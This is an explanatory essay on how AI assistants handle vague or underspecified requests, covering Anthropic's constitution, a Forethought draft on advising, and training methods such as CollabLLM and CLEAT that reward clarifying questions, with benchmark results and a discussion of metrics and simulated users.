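Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation and judgment than on separate rules. Under it, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. An assistant that took "Should I pay off debt or invest?" too literally would never suggest splitting the money, while one that took it too liberally might redesign the user's whole retirement plan.

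The constitution also says that when Claude works on a long task alone, stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for alternatives, such as asking a question and continuing to work in the meantime, or making its choices clear and reversible. A clear, reversible choice is much like a stated assumption that the user can still correct. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

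Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has drafted more specific text about advice. Its *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) describes imagined people facing important decisions and compares the replies its author thought an assistant should give with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often gave a detailed analysis when they could have recognized that they lacked context. For example, when an executive shared a document about how much computing power each team wanted, the models analyzed it in detail instead of asking what constraints the executive faced. This resembles the earlier finding that models asked for clarification even less often after receiving relevant Wikipedia passages.

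According to the draft, it is often important for the assistant to ask questions before giving advice. But if the user wants a recommendation and the assistant has enough context, it should give one. In the draft's ideal reply to a product manager who asks what to do next in their career, the assistant suggests several directions, then asks what is making the manager restless.

The draft also covers options the user left out, which a list of missing facts wouldn't reveal. Under the draft, the assistant should help people who see only two choices find others, and ask whether a very consequential decision needs more time or more people. To avoid being annoying, it should consider whether the user would thank it, now or later. Looking for other options could help with the $10,000 question, where the best one may be an employer's pension match the user never mentioned.

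Forethought calls the note exploratory and its conclusions "very tentative". The author spent a couple of days on it and was the only person who judged the replies, so the note offers useful examples but doesn't measure how often models fail.

### Why ordinary training may favor guessing

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. People compare possible replies to a message, or a reward model trained on their choices scores the replies, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. If raters see only the next reply and not how the conversation would continue, a clarifying question can look like a failure to help.

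Suppose 60% of users who ask about debt have credit card debt. Raters who score only the model's first reply give "pay it off" 8 points out of 10 when it suits the user and 2 when it doesn't, an average of 5.6. They give a clarifying question 4 because it contains no advice. Training on these scores teaches the model to guess. If raters scored the whole conversation instead, the question would earn perhaps 7 points, 8 for leading to suitable advice for everyone minus 1 for the delay, and the model would learn to ask. The bias toward guessing is worse when raters don't know what kind of debt the user has, because they may give the guess 8 points every time.

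Zhang, Knox and Choi offered this explanation as speculation in a 2024 paper, *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. The study of curious questions described earlier provides some indirect support. People in that study who compared replies to someone else's message, much as raters do, often preferred a direct answer. That suggests raters may score questions lower, but it doesn't show that their ratings cause models to guess. Models may also guess because the text they first learned from contains many answers to vague questions, or because developers instruct them to be direct.

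### Rewarding how the conversation turns out

Developers can score a reply by what happens after it. Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated users who meant different things by the same ambiguous question. Each user answered the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. The researchers preferred the clarifying questions that best helped the model work out what each user meant.

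*CollabLLM*, a 2025 paper by Wu, Galley and colleagues, extended this idea to longer conversations. Its reward combines how well the task turns out with how efficient and engaging the conversation is. The researchers tested the trained model with real people on writing tasks.

Both methods need a simulated user and a way to judge whether the conversation went well. Two papers from October 2026 provide these in different ways.

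### Recovering details that the researchers removed

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask what a user wants in an image. Their method creates underspecified requests by removing information from complete ones:

1. Start with a very detailed description of a photograph and split it into separate details.
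2. Hide between 1 and 15 of these details, and have a language model rewrite the rest as a natural request.
3. Let the assistant question a simulated user, who has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. Have the assistant write its own description of the image, and reward it with the share of hidden details the description contains.

If the researchers hid ten details and the final description includes four of them, the reward is 0.4. The training runs 32 conversations for each request and compares each reward with the group's average. Details the assistant can easily guess raise that average, so the training mainly strengthens questions that uncovered additional details.

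Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version with patient simulated users, who answered every question, and another with impatient users, who could stop at any point. About 35% of impatient users would answer five or fewer questions when the limit was ten.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With one question per hidden detail to a patient user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were also impatient.

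The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. This isn't surprising, because the training fixed the maximum number of questions and never rewarded a decision to stop.

This reward would also need changing before it could train an assistant to give advice, because it values every recovered detail equally. That is reasonable for a picture, where each detail is visible. But in the earlier example of a debt at either 8% or 20%, the assistant would earn a full reward for learning the rate, even though the advice would be the same at either rate.

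### CLEAT

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question only if it improves the result. In the paper's example, asking a traveler which airline they prefer doesn't help when both available flights are on the same airline.

To measure a question's value, the method pauses a simulated conversation and continues it several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some continuations the assistant first asks a particular question, and in the others it proceeds as it normally would. The value of the question is

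g = (average score after asking) − (average score after proceeding)

Suppose an assistant advises a simulated user about debt. It scores 0.4 and 0.6 when it answers without asking anything, and 0.7 and 0.9 when it first asks for the interest rate. Asking raises the average score by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8.

The value of information in decision analysis assumes that the decision-maker uses the answer as well as possible. Huang and colleagues instead measure how much the answer helps the model they are training. If the model asks for the interest rate and then ignores it, the question has a value of zero. This measure is useful because models often ignore what users tell them.

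The value of a question also changes during training, rising as the model learns to use answers better and falling as it learns to do well without asking. The researchers therefore train two models together. The main model learns from the scores to choose questions, use the answers and finish the task, while a small controller model learns to predict each question's value. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. Otherwise the main model continues alone, and may still ask its own questions.

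Huang and colleagues tested an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in ten settings, including travel planning and customer service. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained model and 50.5% for the best alternative, which learned by imitating example conversations.

The table compares some of the methods on two tests of how models handle missing information. IN3 contains both vague and complete instructions, and AskMind contains questions with a necessary fact removed.

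| Method | IN3: right about whether to ask | IN3: missing details recovered | AskMind: correct answers | AskMind: every missing point resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66% | 54% | 39% | 24% |
| Value-of-information rule, no training | 72% | 59% | 45% | 26% |
| Training on final scores (GRPO) | 66% | 54% | 40% | 24% |
| CollabLLM | 68% | 56% | 45% | 26% |
| Imitating examples | 77% | 63% | 44% | 26% |
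| CLEAT | 84% | 68% | 48% | 35% |

The third row complicates the explanation based on single replies. GRPO, a standard training method, rewarded the model for how the whole task turned out, yet the model became no better at judging when to ask. Rewarding outcomes may not be enough without information about whether a question contributed to a success, which CLEAT provides by comparing asking with proceeding. But the researchers adapted the rival methods themselves and compared them with CLEAT on only one small model, so larger models might respond differently.

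Size alone didn't solve the problem either. The untrained 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 correctly judged whether to ask on 70% of IN3's instructions, while CLEAT reached 84% with a model less than a third as large.

CLEAT also provides evidence that the most informative questions aren't always the most useful. The model completed 23% of airline customer service tasks when Huang and colleagues trained it to favor questions that revealed the most about the user's goal, and 35% when they trained it to favor questions with the highest predicted value.

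### Why a higher ask rate is a poor goal

CLEAT asked a question on 85.6% of IN3's vague instructions, but an assistant that always asks would score 100% on this measure. Huang and colleagues therefore also report judgment accuracy, the share of all instructions on which the model correctly chose whether to ask or go ahead. CLEAT's judgment accuracy was 83.95%.

Judgment accuracy covers both vague and complete instructions. CLEAT's overall accuracy of 83.95% is lower than its 85.6% on vague instructions, so its accuracy on complete instructions must be below 83.95%. It therefore asked an unnecessary question on more than 16% of the complete instructions, which the ask rate doesn't show.

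Even judgment accuracy can mislead if most of the test instructions are vague. If a test has nine vague instructions for every complete one, an assistant that always asks would score 90%. Developers should report accuracy separately for vague and complete instructions, so that users can see how often a model asks unnecessarily.

Neither measure shows whether the model asked the right question. In one AskBench example, a user asked about the correct order of adjectives, wrongly believing that it depends on word length. Models trained with two other methods asked for clarification, never corrected the mistake, and gave the wrong answer. CLEAT's model questioned the rule and answered correctly.

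The model also has to understand the reply. A simulated traveler who wanted to stay with one airline asked for "the same airline logo on every plane." The untrained model copied this phrase into a search that didn't work, while the trained model found a suitable itinerary. However, a model can answer correctly without recovering all the missing information. On AskMind, CLEAT answered 48% of questions correctly but recovered everything that was missing in only 35%.

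### Can training teach models to show assumptions?

None of these methods specifically trains a model to show its assumptions. CLEAT compares asking with proceeding, but does not distinguish between proceeding silently and stating an assumption. In the image study, the assistant either asked another question or wrote the final description, which the participants never saw.

Scoring only the final answer does little to teach a model to disclose its assumptions, because disclosure helps only when the user corrects a mistake. Training therefore has to include the user's next reply.

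In one of CLEAT's examples, someone asked for a program to calculate an average from a data file but didn't say which column to use. The untrained model used the first column without saying so, while the trained model wrote a program that let the user select a column by name. This comes close to showing the parameter because, like a conditional answer, it leaves the choice open without asking a question.

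Developers could add stated assumptions to CLEAT's comparison. The assistant would continue from the same point in a conversation in three ways: asking a question, answering without stating its assumption, and answering with the assumption stated. A simulated user who knows the correct value could then object to a wrong assumption, but should sometimes overlook it, as real people do.

### What simulated users leave unproved

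The image study provides the best evidence that questions learned from simulated users can help real people. Pranav M R and colleagues showed 76 people six photographs each. For each photograph, participants wrote a request for a matching image, then answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. They used the trained model for half of the photographs and the untrained one for the rest.

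With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained model. Their images also improved nearly twice as much, though both gains were small. On a scale where identical images score 1, the final image's similarity to the photograph was 0.016 higher than that of an image made from the participant's first request, compared with 0.0085 higher with the untrained model.

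The trained model asked fewer questions, but they were about 21 words longer, and a typical conversation had 267 words instead of 195. The researchers didn't measure whether people found this easier or harder.

The impatient simulated users would answer only a fixed number of questions, no matter how useful the questions were. Real participants instead stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough. A model trained with simulated users who lose patience differently from real people could learn to stop asking questions at the wrong time.

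Advice is harder to test than image requests. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants could look at the photograph whenever they wanted, so they always knew the right answer. Someone asking how much investment risk to take may have no settled preference to report, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may not extend to uncertain or changing preferences.

Huang and colleagues didn't test CLEAT with real users. The same AI model played the user and did the AI-based judging, so the assistant may have learned to suit that model. CLEAT's training also requires repeating the same conversation with and without a question, which isn't possible with a real person. Developers could instead randomly choose which users the assistant questions, then compare the results across many people.

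Neither training method fully accounts for the burden that questions place on users. Huang and colleagues can subtract a penalty for each question, but they set it to zero unless a test specifies another value. The reward in the image study includes no penalty for questions, although simulated users may stop answering. A simulated user can reveal a debt or an illness without embarrassment, so this training doesn't teach a model to avoid questions that many real people would rather not answer.
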